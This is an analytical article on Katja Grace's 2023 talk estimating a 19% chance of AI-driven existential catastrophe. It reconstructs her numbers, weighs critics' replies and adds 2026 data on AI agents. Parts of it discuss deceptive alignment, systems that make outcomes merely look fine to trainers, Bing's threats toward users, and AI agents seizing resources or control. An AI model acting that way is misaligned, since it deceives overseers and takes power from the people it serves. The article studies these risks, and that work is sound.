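# Katja Grace's "Will AI end everything? A guide to guessing": the argument, the numbers and the reception

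## What led to the talk, 2008 to early 2023

*Will AI end everything? A guide to guessing* is a 2023 talk by Katja Grace about how likely AI is to ruin humanity's long-term future. Grace is lead researcher at AI Impacts, a nonprofit that studies where artificial intelligence is heading. She gave the talk in late February in Oakland, California, at EA Global: Bay Area, a conference for effective altruists, who try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. She put numbers on the parts of the question, said she was making them up, and arrived at a 19% chance of doom. She advised the audience not to take much notice of that figure because she might change it the next day.

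Doom here means an existential catastrophe, which is either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. A world in which people survive but never again have a say in what happens would count. People who worry about AI share their estimates of the probability that it will cause such a catastrophe, which they call "p(doom)". These estimates are hard to compare because people define doom differently and set different time limits or, like Grace, none.

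The conference ran from 24 to 26 February at the Oakland Marriott, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *EA Global*, a notice of the event. The organisers' announcement, also titled *EA Global*, listed only an opening reception for Friday the 24th, so Grace almost certainly spoke on the 25th or 26th. Her transcript went up on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on 25 May 2023. A recording may have been out earlier. TYPE III AUDIO's *Katja Grace*, a list of her interviews and talks, dates it 7 April, though another podcast directory gives 26 May. When AI Impacts ran her essay *We don't trade with ants* (2023) that January, it added a note that the piece came from her personal blog, World Spirit Sock Puppet. The forum post of the talk has no such note, and AI Impacts' *Sitemap* (2023), which lists the group's blog posts for the year, does not include the talk, so the forum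 transcript was probably the only written version.

### A late reply to Anna Salamon

Grace opened the talk with a story about her first day in America, in 2008, when she also visited Oakland for the first time. Anna Salamon, who later co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, had agreed to look after her for a couple of days, though they were strangers. Salamon explained AI risk to her and told her to stop what she was doing and work on it. Grace was not convinced, but said she would think about it. She presented the talk as an update on that thinking and apologized for not always finishing things quickly.

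By then the thinking had long been her job, which she describes in the New Yorker profile *OK DOOMER* as "thinking about whether A.I. will destroy the world." She came to it from human ecology and philosophy, as she told Daniel Filan, in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, a podcast interview of 2021. The method of AI Impacts, which she co-founded, was to take a question too big to attack head-on, such as whether AI might drive humanity extinct, and break it into smaller questions, then break those up again until somebody could answer one. That is how a group concerned with superintelligence came to look into how good cotton gins were just before Eli Whitney's. (If technologies often improve in sudden jumps, AI might too.)

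In the same interview, Grace told Filan that she thought projects worked less well when their output was a researcher's own overall judgment. Other people can't tell whether they would have weighed the considerations the same way, whereas they can use a fact about cotton gins in their own thinking. By that standard, a talk ending in "19%" looks like a poor project. Grace addressed this by showing each step of the guess, so that listeners could replace the steps they disliked.

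### The holes in the basic argument

Six months before the conference, on 31 August 2022, Grace published a list of holes in the usual argument for existential risk from AI, under the title *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She had pieced the argument together from reading and from countless conversations with people in the field. It has three parts:

1. Superhuman AI systems, if people build them, will probably be goal-directed. Such systems are worth money, training may produce them by accident, and a system whose goals clash with one another has some reason to make itself more consistent.
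2. The outcomes they want will be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify a safe goal, or how to install a chosen goal in a trained system. Goals that pay for a while and turn deadly later are easy to find, for instance "maximise company revenue" and nothing else.
3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad. They might destroy humanity quickly, or gain control of the future gradually by accumulating power and resources.

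Grace's objection to the first part is that "goal-directed" may mean something different there than in the second. Utility maximisation is what makes most goals deadly. A utility maximiser always takes the action that, given its beliefs, does best on a single scale covering every possible outcome, and it has a use for nearly everything within reach. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if energy runs short, each has a reason to take it from the other.

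Customers, though, want systems that will pursue the objectives they are given, and Grace thought that a great many systems could do so without maximising anything. Her extreme example is a house-tidying machine made entirely of if-then reflexes, which would never look for a strange new way to tidy the house because no part of it searches for solutions. She also describes AI systems that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. They plan and forecast, but they do not build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because nobody designed them to behave that way.

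How reassuring this is depends on how closely real systems resemble maximisers. No physical system can be a perfect maximiser, because the calculation is intractable. But Grace thought humans were already enough like maximisers to be alarming, even though they may not be very close to perfect ones. She also said she did not know what kind of system present-day training most naturally produces.

On the second part, Grace asked how far an AI's values can stray from human values before the result is a catastrophe. People want different things, and might still do so after unlimited reflection, so human values cover a range. A person should expect no worse from an AI whose values fall within that range than from some other human deciding the future. An argument for doom must therefore show that an AI's values would fall too far from human values, not just that nobody can align an AI perfectly.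 Grace called this distance *d* and found it plausible that *d* would be very small for systems trained to have human-like goals. Her major exception was deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves as its trainers want because that serves other goals it holds. In that case *d* could be almost anything, however good the behaviour in training. The strength of this reply to the basic argument therefore depends on how confident one is that training does not produce deceptive systems.

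A shorter entry, late in the list, most resembles the talk. Whether AI systems can take over presumably depends on how much thinking they do between them. They probably cannot if all of them together are slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann, but they probably can if they match a million present-day civilisations. It also depends on how much of the thinking is goal-directed, how much of that goes to the systems' own goals instead of the work people gave them, and how much goes to taking over the world. Grace calls this resource cognitive labor, meaning useful thinking, by humans or machines, that someone can direct at one goal or another. The basic argument, as she understood it, did not give values for these quantities, and in Oakland she guessed them.

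Grace also applied the whole argument to corporations. They pursue goals that are not quite humanity's, and they can do things far beyond any individual, so with a few words changed the argument implies that they will wreck the future, which hardly anyone expects. A defender can reply that corporations consist of people who restrain them, or that they are not smart or coherent enough to be deadly. But the defender then has to specify how smart and how coherent an AI would have to be.

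She does roughly the same with every premise, turning what sounds like a yes-or-no matter into a question of amount. She concluded that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, and that she did not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. She said she had not reviewed the literature first. The holes on her list are steps in the argument that she did not know how to fill in, and she allowed that somebody else might already have done so.

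Grace meant the essay as a step towards reference pages for AI Impacts. On 12 February 2023, twelve days before the conference opened, she was editing one of those pages, *Will malign AI agents control the future?*, on the group's wiki. The page concludes that the evidence suggests a substantial risk, but that no argument known to the group appears strongly compelling. It then grades four arguments. The best, graded "not watertight", is that AI development will produce powerful agents with undesirable goals. A more familiar argument, graded lower, is that humans dominate other species by being cleverer and will therefore lose control to anything cleverer still. Grace judged it invalid as it stands because intelligence among animals does not generally go with dominance; she had pointed out in the 2022 essay that elephants do not rule gnats.

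A risk can be substantial even when no argument for it is compelling, because a few half-convincing arguments for a terrible outcome can leave it with a sizeable probability. AI Impacts concedes that the size of that probability depends strongly on one's prior, meaning the probability one would give, before hearing any details, to some arbitrary risk being enough to destroy the world. Two careful readers of the same page could therefore reach very different estimates. In its newsletter for the first quarter, AI Impacts (2023) described its pages on arguments for AI risk as still in progress.

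### What Grace asked, and why she wanted listeners to guess

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could write essays and computer code on request, at the end of November 2022. In early February 2023, Microsoft began letting testers use a chat version of its search engine Bing, and within days some were posting conversations in which it threatened people.

Grace used ChatGPT and Bing to illustrate the distinction between agents and tool AI, which the talk relies on. In her sense, an agent has values and controls how cognitive labor is used, and a system can be more or less of an agent. Tool AI does useful work without pursuing goals of its own, as a calculator or Google Maps does. She hoped ChatGPT was a tool. Bing's threats looked a bit like an attempt to achieve something, though she hoped they were not.

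Grace then separated two questions that people tend to confuse. The first is whether AI will literally kill everyone. The second is whether humans will get to bring about the good things they hope for in the long run, or whether AI will take control of the future and prevent it. She was mostly interested in the second, and her slide for this part reads "Losing the future". The two questions are closely related, as she thought, but her choice affects what the final number means. Killing everyone is one way AI could take the future from humanity, but other ways leave people alive, so a 19% chance of losing the future is compatible with a much lower chance that AI kills everyone.

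She also objected to people calling AI risk abstract. She said the abstraction lies in how people think about the risk. In 1935, she argued, the Second World War had not happened yet either, but it would have been strange to call it abstract. She acknowledged that the rest of her talk would be fairly abstract.

Grace then presented a picture of what she called the landscape of guessing. It includes several scenarios in which AI destroys the future, evidence bearing on each, and a thought bubble where a person turns all this into a guess. Other people, with their own guesses, are outside the bubble. Grace advised people to form their own guess before mixing in other people's views, or at least to keep the two tasks separate.

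Guesses from outside the bubble varied widely, so anyone who wanted to defer had to decide whom to trust. A few weeks after the conference, Astral Codex Ten (2023), the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, listed the probabilities that various concerned people gave. They ranged from 2%, from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, to apparently above 90%, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. Grace had been wary of expert opinion for years, although she was lead author of a well-known survey of AI researchers. According to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *How well can we actually predict the future?*, she thought that forecasts of when AI would outdo people at various jobs should count as only weak evidence.

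She gave three reasons for guessing first. A community in which many people have thought a question through is less exposed to an information cascade, where each person adopts the view of those before and the crowd's agreement rests on a few people's thinking. People also find it easier to work on a problem if they understand why it is one, and so really believe in it. Finally, knowing exactly why something is a problem makes it easier to see what to do about it.

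Only the first of these is about getting the answer right, and it concerns the community's answer more than the individual's. Grace thought a newcomer's private guess could be much worse than an expert's and still be worth making, because it adds an independent view and teaches the newcomer something. The appeal to motivation is shakier, because it assumes that people who look closely at the argument will become more worried. Some will surely become less worried, and Grace herself had looked closely and written a long list of holes in it. She also did not tell anyone to act on a private guess alone. Before acting, she said, people should listen to others and combine the views. When she posted the transcript in May, she reported that the most common feedback was that the talk had helped people feel able to think about such things for themselves. She allowed that it might have done so in the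 way modern art can, by leading a visitor to decide that a five-year-old could have made it.

Even the thought bubble contained more than Grace had time to cover, so she took one scenario from it, in which bad AI agents control the future, and the argument for that scenario that she had graded highest on the wiki. She chose this argument because she believed it was the main reason some people arrive at very high probabilities of doom. She said that anyone who wanted an overall probability should think about the other scenarios and arguments too.

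Grace put the argument on a slide in four lines: there will be very smart AI, it will have goals, the goals will be bad, and if all that holds, the future is bad. She immediately told the audience that she did not believe the last line, because even if some AI systems were smart and had bad goals, the rest of the world together might still win.

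## How the 2023 talk gets from made-up inputs to 19%

Whether the rest of the world could beat the AI systems with bad goals depends on how much AI each side has, and the four-line argument doesn't include amounts. Grace replaced that argument with a comparison of how much thinking will go toward bad futures and how much will go toward good ones.

### Thinking as a resource

Grace compared thinking to gasoline. A person starts the year with a year's supply and by the end has used it on some goals and not others. The world uses about 8 billion years of thinking annually, roughly one for each person alive. She counts nearly everything a brain does for a purpose as thinking, including the small adjustments that keep someone upright while crossing a room.

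AI changes this in two ways. First, it produces thinking industrially, so there could be far more of it, and nobody knows who will get the new supply. Today each person gets the thinking of one brain, and most people sell some of it to an employer and keep the rest. Grace (2026) argued in *AI*, a short essay restating the idea, that the part they keep matters because they use it to work out their political interests, negotiate and act on their own behalf. All of this gets harder against an opponent with vastly more thinking available. Second, AI may add new agents with unknown values to the world. Grace doubts that either change alone would cause extinction, but she worries that most of the new thinking will end up with the new agents.

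The quantified argument asks four questions:

1. How much new cognitive labor will there be?
2. How much of it will AI agents control?
3. What fraction of those agents' goals involve bad futures?
4. How much of all this thinking will go to good futures?

A fifth question follows from the answers: if more thinking serves bad futures than good ones, will the future actually be bad?

Grace dealt with the first question in two lines of a slide. She wrote that there will eventually be a lot more of the new thinking than of the human kind, "So let's ignore" the existing human supply, which she called a tiny pool beside an ocean. Everything after that concerns how the new thinking divides up.

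This is reasonable for a distant enough future, but it limits the period her numbers can describe. If AI did only as much thinking as people do, a 14% share of AI's thinking would be 7% of the total, and whatever thinking people put toward good futures would count against that 7%. The simplification also leaves out a question Grace had raised in 2022, how much thinking AI would need to take over. And it weights all thinking equally, so an hour a robot spends keeping its balance counts as much as an hour another system spends planning a coup.

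### Four guesses and a share of 14%

Grace then guessed four numbers:

- 28% of AI systems are agents. She used this as a rough proxy for the share of AI thinking that happens inside agents, which would be wrong if a typical agent did much more thinking than a typical tool.
- Agents spend 50% of their thinking on their own goals. The rest goes on whatever people built them to do. She thought the figure could be very low if systems have to compete for customers, and high if they don't.
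- Agents capture 20% of the thinking that tool AI does.
- 50% of agents' goals are bad. A goal can qualify without being malicious, if it would take all the resources and leave none for anything people want.

From these she got a 14% share of cognitive labor going to bad goals. She did not show the sum, but it is possible to reconstruct one that fits. Take 100 hours of AI thinking. Agents do 28 of them and spend 14 on their own goals. Tools do the other 72, of which agents capture a fifth, or 14.4. That gives agents 28.4 hours to use as they like, and half of those hours serve bad goals:

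(0.28 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.142

This is a reconstruction, and it could be wrong even though it gives 14%. Multiplying 0.28 by 0.5 also gives 0.14, but that shorter calculation leaves out the tools and assumes every agent has bad goals, so the longer one is much more likely.

If it is right, about half of the result comes from the thinking that agents capture from tools (7.2 hours, compared with 7 hours of their own thinking). That half depends on the 20%, the only input Grace did not defend at all. She said she would not go into more detail, then guessed.

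The table below shows how much each guess matters by changing one input to the formula at a time and keeping the others at Grace's values.

| Change | Share of AI thinking serving bad goals |
|---|---|
| No change | 14% |
| Agents capture none of the tools' thinking | 7% |
| 25% of agents' goals are bad | 7% |
| Agents spend all their thinking on their own goals | 21% |
| All AI systems are agents | 25% |
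| All of agents' goals are bad | 28% |

The answer is proportional to the share of goals that are bad, so halving that share halves the answer. The share of systems that are agents has a surprisingly weak effect, considering how much of the talk Grace spent on it. Turning a tool into an agent raises the share of its thinking that serves AI goals only from 20% to 50%, and half of those goals are harmless. Even if every system were an agent, the answer would be only 25%.

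The formula breaks down at the other end because, with no agents, it still assigns 10% of AI thinking to bad goals, even though there would be no agents to capture the tools. The 20% must depend on how many agents there are and how capable they are, so anyone who changes the first guess a lot should change this one too.

Grace's calculation also omits a possibility she raised early in the talk, that the new thinking might go to people with bad goals. The 14% therefore excludes cases such as a dictator with a huge supply of obedient tools.

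### Why an average share is not a probability

The 14% is a share of thinking, averaged over every way the future might go. It is not the chance of doom, because the same average is compatible with almost any probability of doom.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of AI thinking goes to good futures in every possible world. If 14% goes to bad futures in every world, there is no chance that bad futures get more thinking than good ones. If bad futures instead get 40% of the thinking in 27% of worlds and 4.6% in the rest, the average is still about 14% (0.27 × 40 + 0.73 × 4.6 = 14.2), but there is a 27% chance that they get more thinking than good ones.

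The 40% worlds don't need extreme inputs either. If 60% of systems are agents, which spend 70% of their thinking on their own goals and capture 30% of the tools' thinking, and 75% of their goals are bad, the result is 40.5%. Each of these inputs is higher than Grace's. If the circumstances that produce many agents also tend to produce agents that take more of the thinking for their own goals, such worlds are more common than they would be if the inputs varied independently.

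The same confusion has come up before in arguments about aliens. On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagined God flipping a coin and making 10 billion alien civilizations on heads and none on tails. The average is 5 billion, but an empty sky shouldn't surprise anyone. He was explaining *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), which gives a toy example. The chance that a star produces intelligent life is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to its midpoint of 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion per star, which implies 100 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars and almost no chance of an empty galaxy. When Sandberg and colleagues drew the factors at random instead, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time.

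Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* applies this to AI risk and shows how much the result depends on what the numbers are. Bates surveyed 42 people on six steps that would all have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. Bates then multiplied randomly chosen answers to each question, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and the geometric mean, a kind of average that very low values drag down, was 1.6%. Bates preferred the lower figure.

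But each of those simulated worlds already comes with a probability of catastrophe. Someone who does not know which world is real should take the plain average of those probabilities, which stays high, as the chance of catastrophe. Grace's 14% can't be used this way because it is a share of thinking, and getting a probability requires counting the worlds in which that share exceeds the share going to good futures. Uncertainty makes the typical world look safer in Bates's model, but it can raise the probability of doom in Grace's. It does so in the invented example, where certainty about the average would have meant no risk.

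### The model behind 27%

Grace told the audience that 14% wasn't very helpful because it lumped all the possible worlds together. She said that after making her slides, she had built a better model, with a distribution for each quantity. In that model, the probability that bad futures get more cognitive labor than good ones is 27%.

Grace does not appear to have published the calculation behind the 19%. Her slides stop at 14%, and her 2026 essay, which credits the talk for the idea, has no numbers. In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a wiki page last revised in September 2024, Grace and her co-authors say that whether the argument succeeds is a quantitative question, but they don't give the quantities. So outsiders can't check how wide her distributions were or whether she treated the inputs as correlated.

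The model's fourth question was what share of thinking goes to good futures. Grace said only that people put their thinking into all sorts of things, that it was hard to know what fraction served good futures, and that she had made something up. In the reconstruction, people end up directing 71.6 of every 100 hours of AI thinking, counting both the tools they keep and the work that agents do for them. Much of that would presumably go to everyday tasks such as spreadsheets and holiday bookings. If less than about a fifth of it goes toward a good long-run future, the 14.2 hours directed at bad goals are enough for those goals to win even in the average world, assuming that AI agents with harmless goals don't help. If half of it does, bad goals win only if they get two and a half times their average share of thinking. Changing this unexplained input could therefore move the 27% a long way in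 either direction.

*AI Probability Trees*, an interview Nathan Young did with Grace after the talk, is the closest thing in print. Unlike the talk, it uses a chain of probabilities and stops at 2040. Grace gave a 50% chance that by then AI tools could run a civil service department with a hundredth of the staff. Given that, she put 70% on agentic AI controlling most resources, then 90% on its achieving its goals, and 50% on those goals being bad. She also allowed a 25% chance that policy would slow AI by ten years, which would remove 30% of the badness. Combining these numbers gives just under 15%.

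In *AI Probability Trees*, Young reports that Grace first put the probability of bad goals at 25%, then raised it to 50% because she felt the overall results were too low. With her first answer, the chain would have ended at about 7%. A person can reasonably trust an overall impression more than a guess about one part, and correct the guess to fit. But to that extent the impression is an input to the total, so the total can't independently support it. It is unknown whether Grace arrived at the 50% in the talk the same way.

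### From 27% to 18%

Even if more thinking serves bad futures than good ones, the world is not necessarily lost. Grace gave two reasons for lowering the probability of doom, and said she would probably put it at something like 18%.

One consideration is that bad goals differ from each other. If people who want a good future mostly want the same one, while the AI agents want many different bad ones, the agents will work against each other as well as against the people. If a 40% share is split evenly among ten rival goals, each has 4%, and the 30% behind a good future might beat any of them. This works only if people are more united than the agents, which is far from obvious. It also requires the agents to fight. If ten of them agree to divide the future, people get no more of it than if one agent had won outright.

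The other reason is that thinking isn't the only resource. If an AI system cannot own property or earn money, the gains from its cleverness go to its owner. The wiki has a broader version of this doubt. The usual argument assumes that an advantage in intelligence will eventually outweigh every disadvantage in other resources, and AI Impacts does not know why it would.

How much an AI's lack of money protects people depends on how quickly the takeover happens. Grace's slide for this step included a fast and a slow scenario. In the slow scenario, ownership is a serious obstacle for as long as the law holds and people don't change it, a subject she has since written more about. It hardly matters in the fast scenario, because a system that can destroy humanity in a week doesn't need money.

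She did not say how much each reason lowered her estimate. If all of the 18% lies in worlds where bad futures get more thinking, the chance of doom in those worlds is 18/27, or two-thirds. It would be somewhat lower if she also thought that bad futures could win with a minority of the thinking. For example, a 3% risk in the other 73% of worlds would contribute about 2 points, reducing the chance in the first group to 59%. In the interview with Young, she gave 90% at the comparable step, although that was for worlds in which AI agents already control most resources and money is presumably no longer an obstacle for them.

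### The final 19%

Grace then raised some worries about the argument as a whole, but they didn't change her estimate much. Its concepts were vague, few people had tested it, and it probably committed the "multiple stage fallacy", the alleged error of getting too low a probability by multiplying many separate estimates. She suspected that the people who collected the arguments for AI risk had been more interested in explaining the danger than in checking whether it was real. She also suspected herself of the opposite bias, because she would rather conclude that things are fine.

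Grace's overall probability of doom was 19%. The 18% covers only the scenario in which bad AI agents control the future, which leaves about one percentage point for all the other ways AI could ruin the long-term future, including a dictator with obedient AI tools.

The 19% is only one percentage point above the 18%, which leaves very little for the other scenarios, given her advice to include them. She probably did not get 19% by estimating those scenarios and adding them to the 18%, because she came up with the 19% first. It was what she had thought that morning, when, as she put it, she could think more clearly because she wasn't standing on a stage. She offered the 18% during the talk, with the words "if I'm gonna make up a number at this point". She may have believed that the other scenarios add almost nothing, but the gap between the two numbers is weak evidence of that.

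The 19% has no end date either, unlike the 15% in the interview. Taken literally, it covers any AI catastrophe at any time. Some people who discussed the argument with Grace asked about worlds in which a few fairly agentic AI systems with bad goals exist but aren't yet winning, since disaster might only be delayed there. She thought the concern was reasonable but didn't count these worlds as doomed, because hardly anything is safe forever and it's too much to ask for a story in which everything certainly stays fine. She preferred to count situations in which people seem likely to soon die or have everything taken from them.

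## Why those inputs: the reasons given in 2023 and the evidence since

Grace argued at length for only two of her inputs, the 28% of AI systems that are agents and the 50% of agents' goals that are bad. She found the arguments on both sides ambiguous and tried to pick a middling number for each input.

### The pull towards agents

Grace's favorite argument for expecting AI agents was economic. People can tell an agent what they want and leave it to do the job, while a tool needs a person to operate it. Employers pay people partly for this ability to work without an operator, so they would plausibly pay for it in AI. But Grace thought this showed only that some systems would be agents, and she thought buyers would want much less than extreme agency.

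She placed agency on a spectrum, though she said that was probably too simple. Rocks are at the bottom, humans are somewhere in the middle, and the perfect maximizer, which she again considered infeasible, is at the top.

She uses a wedding planner as an example of where buyers would stop. A couple wants the planner to choose flowers and music, but not to try to fix the family's problems to improve the seating arrangement. AI Impacts later made a similar point about horses, which are weakly agentic and plausibly worth much more than a horse that zealously optimized for something.

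A reader on the EA Forum thought the wedding example misleading. The reader argued that people object to a planner who meddles in the family because they assume the planner would be bad at it. If they knew the planner was excellent with finances and family troubles, they would probably ask for something broader, like "just make my life better". The reader was already giving GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time, many kinds of task, and thought products with a narrow purpose exist because they are easier to make well.

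Grace had partly conceded this when she said that things could be different if the planner were known to be very good. The reader is probably right that buyers will want more agency as systems improve. But the couple has to worry about both whether the planner is competent and whether the planner wants what they want, and better systems settle only the first.

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, two AI safety researchers, had gone further in October 2022, in a reply to Grace's essay of that August. They called a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective, however it works internally. An AI can drive a car across town without doing anything strange, but if people ask for something that all of humanity has failed to do, such as preventing all diseases, a system that reliably succeeds must, almost by definition, find new ways to do it. Jenner and Treutlein expected most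 of these ways to include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes easy objectives harder. For example, an election is harder to win once the other side also has a powerful AI placing its advertisements.

This is a good reason to doubt that buyers will be content with wedding planners forever. It doesn't show that the resulting system would have a goal beyond the one it was given. The claim about most routes is an intuition, which Jenner and Treutlein supported by pointing to the unintended side effects of present-day training. They expected these side effects to become more dangerous as objectives got harder.

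Agency might also arise without anybody wanting it. To train a network to recognize cats, engineers start with random settings, then repeatedly show it pictures and adjust every setting slightly towards the right answer. They end up with software that does the job, but they have little idea what kind of software it is. If being an agent is an efficient way to do many jobs, this process may produce agents. Training systems to copy humans could also produce them, because humans are somewhat agentic. Grace offered Bing's threats as a possible example.

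Her last argument is that consistent agents are more efficient. They don't undo their own work, so they get more from the same amount of thinking and might come to control more and more over time. Some people conclude that in the long run everything will be very agentic. The argument is stronger for an estimate with no end date, like Grace's, because even a small advantage has time to compound. But it holds only if agents compete fairly freely, and at present people choose which systems to run.

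### What agents do in 2026

Companies have since started selling AI systems that they call agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, analyzes the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of a sample of individual users had delegated at least one task that would take a person over eight hours. An AI model estimated those times, and Codex still had few individual users.

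The 28% stands for agents' share of AI thinking. Counting users understates that share, because an agent working through a long task produces far more than a chatbot answering a question. Inside OpenAI, Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for business use. Johnston and colleagues found that the median researcher there generated more than 50 times as much model output in June 2026 as in the previous November. By mid-August, the research organization was getting 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI is unusually well suited to agents, since its staff know the models well and pay little to use them. But if "agent" means a system that acts on a person's behalf, agents there almost certainly do much more than 28% of the AI thinking.

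It is easy to overstate how long AI models can work alone. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is how long a skilled human takes to do the task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed little under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

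A 27-hour horizon does not mean a model runs unattended for 27 hours. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) makes this point about an earlier METR figure and reports running times for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median turn, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. These figures are nearly a year old, and the longest turns have probably lengthened since.

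Agents also succeed less often in real work than the benchmark suggests. At OpenAI, they completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had measured in its own work. Both the benchmark and OpenAI's figures show rapid improvement, though, and the present level matters less for an estimate about the distant future than whether people keep delegating more.

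Anthropic's data partly test the wedding planner example. Users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions when they were new to it, and in more than 40% by their 750th session. As the forum reader expected, people hand over more as they come to trust the system. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they were still watching it. Across Anthropic's wider business, a human appeared to be involved in 73% of the actions that agents took with tools. The share was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%), perhaps because approving every step of a long job is impractical.

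Buyers still have reasons to keep some jobs narrow. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Like designing an evaluation, following a broad instruction such as "make my life better" takes a lot of judgment.

### Whether they have goals of their own

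Anthropic counts an AI system as an agent if it has tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. Grace's agents have values and control how thinking is used, so a system with no values could meet Anthropic's definition but not hers.

In 2024, AI Impacts adopted a definition that falls in between. Under it, a system is goal-directed if it systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world more likely than others. It need not be consistent, since humans aren't. A coding agent that works for an hour to make a program pass its tests seems to qualify. But that goal is the user's, and usage data can't show whether the agent has others, because an agent that wanted people to keep running it might deliver the same program as one that cared only about the program.

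So the growth of commercial agents is good evidence for a figure above 28% only on the broad definition, and anyone who adopts that definition should also lower Grace's guess that agents spend half their thinking on their own goals. If 80% of AI thinking happens in agents, and they spend a tenth of it on their own goals, that is 8% of all AI thinking, less than the 14% implied by Grace's figures (leaving aside what agents capture from tools). The growth of agents does make it less likely that people will avoid the problem by building only tools.

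### Why the goals might be bad

Grace's argument about bad goals starts with conflict over resources, which she had illustrated in 2022 with an example about red things and cubes. In the talk, Alice wants as many cupcakes as possible at a party, Bob wants really good music, and each would like to spend all of their shared $200. Grace wondered how many goals conflict like this, since plenty don't require all the resources in the universe. Conflict is also less serious when the goals are similar. If Alice likes music nearly as much as cupcakes, she might be fine with Bob spending all the money.

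Some people argue that an AI's goals won't be close to ours, because there are so many possible values that a system with different ones is probably bad. Grace thought this a pretty bad argument, because there are also many ways to arrange metal and people still make cars. She is right that the number of possible values proves little, but carmakers can test a car by driving it, and it is much less clear that anyone can test an AI's values before relying on them.

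A better argument is that value is fragile, so a small departure from human values loses most of what people care about. In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, someone writes down human values but forgets boredom, and the future is fine in most respects but unbearably dull. Grace replied that machine learning doesn't tend to make this sort of mistake. An AI that has learned to draw faces doesn't leave out the nose, and it draws faces better than she can. Perhaps an AI could also learn her values more accurately than she could write them down.

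She also repeated her point from 2022 that human values cover a range, which she now pictured as many small overlapping clouds, one for each person. An AI's values could therefore be some distance from her own without causing disaster.

Jenner and Treutlein accepted that some small errors are harmless. Suppose *U* scores outcomes by what people want, *U′* scores them by what the AI wants, and the two scores differ by at most ε for every outcome. The AI's favorite outcome is then at most 2ε worse for people than the best available one, because the AI can overrate its favorite by at most ε and underrate the best by at most ε. They thought differences between humans are mostly of this kind.

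They feared errors that are tiny in situations people understand and enormous in some that people don't. Trainers reward what looks good to them, so an AI that brings about a situation where everything looks fine but isn't earns as much reward as one that really succeeds. They made a similar reply about faces. To draw a convincing face, a system produces another example of something it has seen many times, but it has no examples of superhuman performance to copy. The obvious way to go beyond the examples is to search for the image that an AI judge of faces scores highest, and that image is not a face. Grace had mentioned this problem herself and said the result would be horrifying.

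This reply is convincing for systems that search hard for the highest-scoring outcome, but it gives much less reason to worry about a system that behaves like a horse. The same imperfect values are therefore more likely to count as bad in a more agentic system, which means Grace's two inputs are connected.

Grace also asked why an AI would learn enough about the world to act in it but learn human values badly. Jenner and Treutlein thought such an AI might know well what people want. That helps only if trainers can make it pursue its best understanding of what people want, rather than a substitute goal it picked up in training.

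Many goals are short-term, and Grace found those less alarming. She wanted a green card and had not tried to take over the world to get one. If she were smarter, she thought, she would just find a more efficient way to get it. But she also argued that selection favors long-term goals, because in 50 years the systems that have them will be the ones still around accumulating resources. Jenner and Treutlein added that even a goal spanning a few years is dangerous if an AI can take over the world within one year, and they thought a year was an overestimate. Grace's green card comparison is still fair for an AI that can't take over nearly that fast.

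### Why people might build such systems anyway

If good goals are hard to find, people could choose not to build AI systems with goals. Grace doubted that they would, because a system may be profitable right away while its harms come later and fall on others. People also make mistakes, and their views on how dangerous these systems are differ so much that many people must be wrong.

Jenner and Treutlein agreed that people mostly won't build a system they know will end badly. They worried about cases where trial and error fails, either because nobody notices a slow decline, or because methods of controlling AI work up to some level of capability and then suddenly stop working. Even if a slightly superhuman system couldn't overpower humanity, they expected AI to keep improving until some systems could. One commenter objected that the level of capability needed would rise, since people will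 get better at controlling AI and can use some systems to keep others in check. Jenner and Treutlein agreed that this was important, but said nobody yet knew how to make it work well enough.

AI Impacts also argues that even a reliable way to give AI good goals would not determine the goals of a whole population of systems, because different people would choose different goals and the safer systems might not be the cheaper ones. However, an AI with odd values may still behave well when its circumstances reward it for doing so, as people with odd values often do.

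### Whether training gives AI the goals people intend

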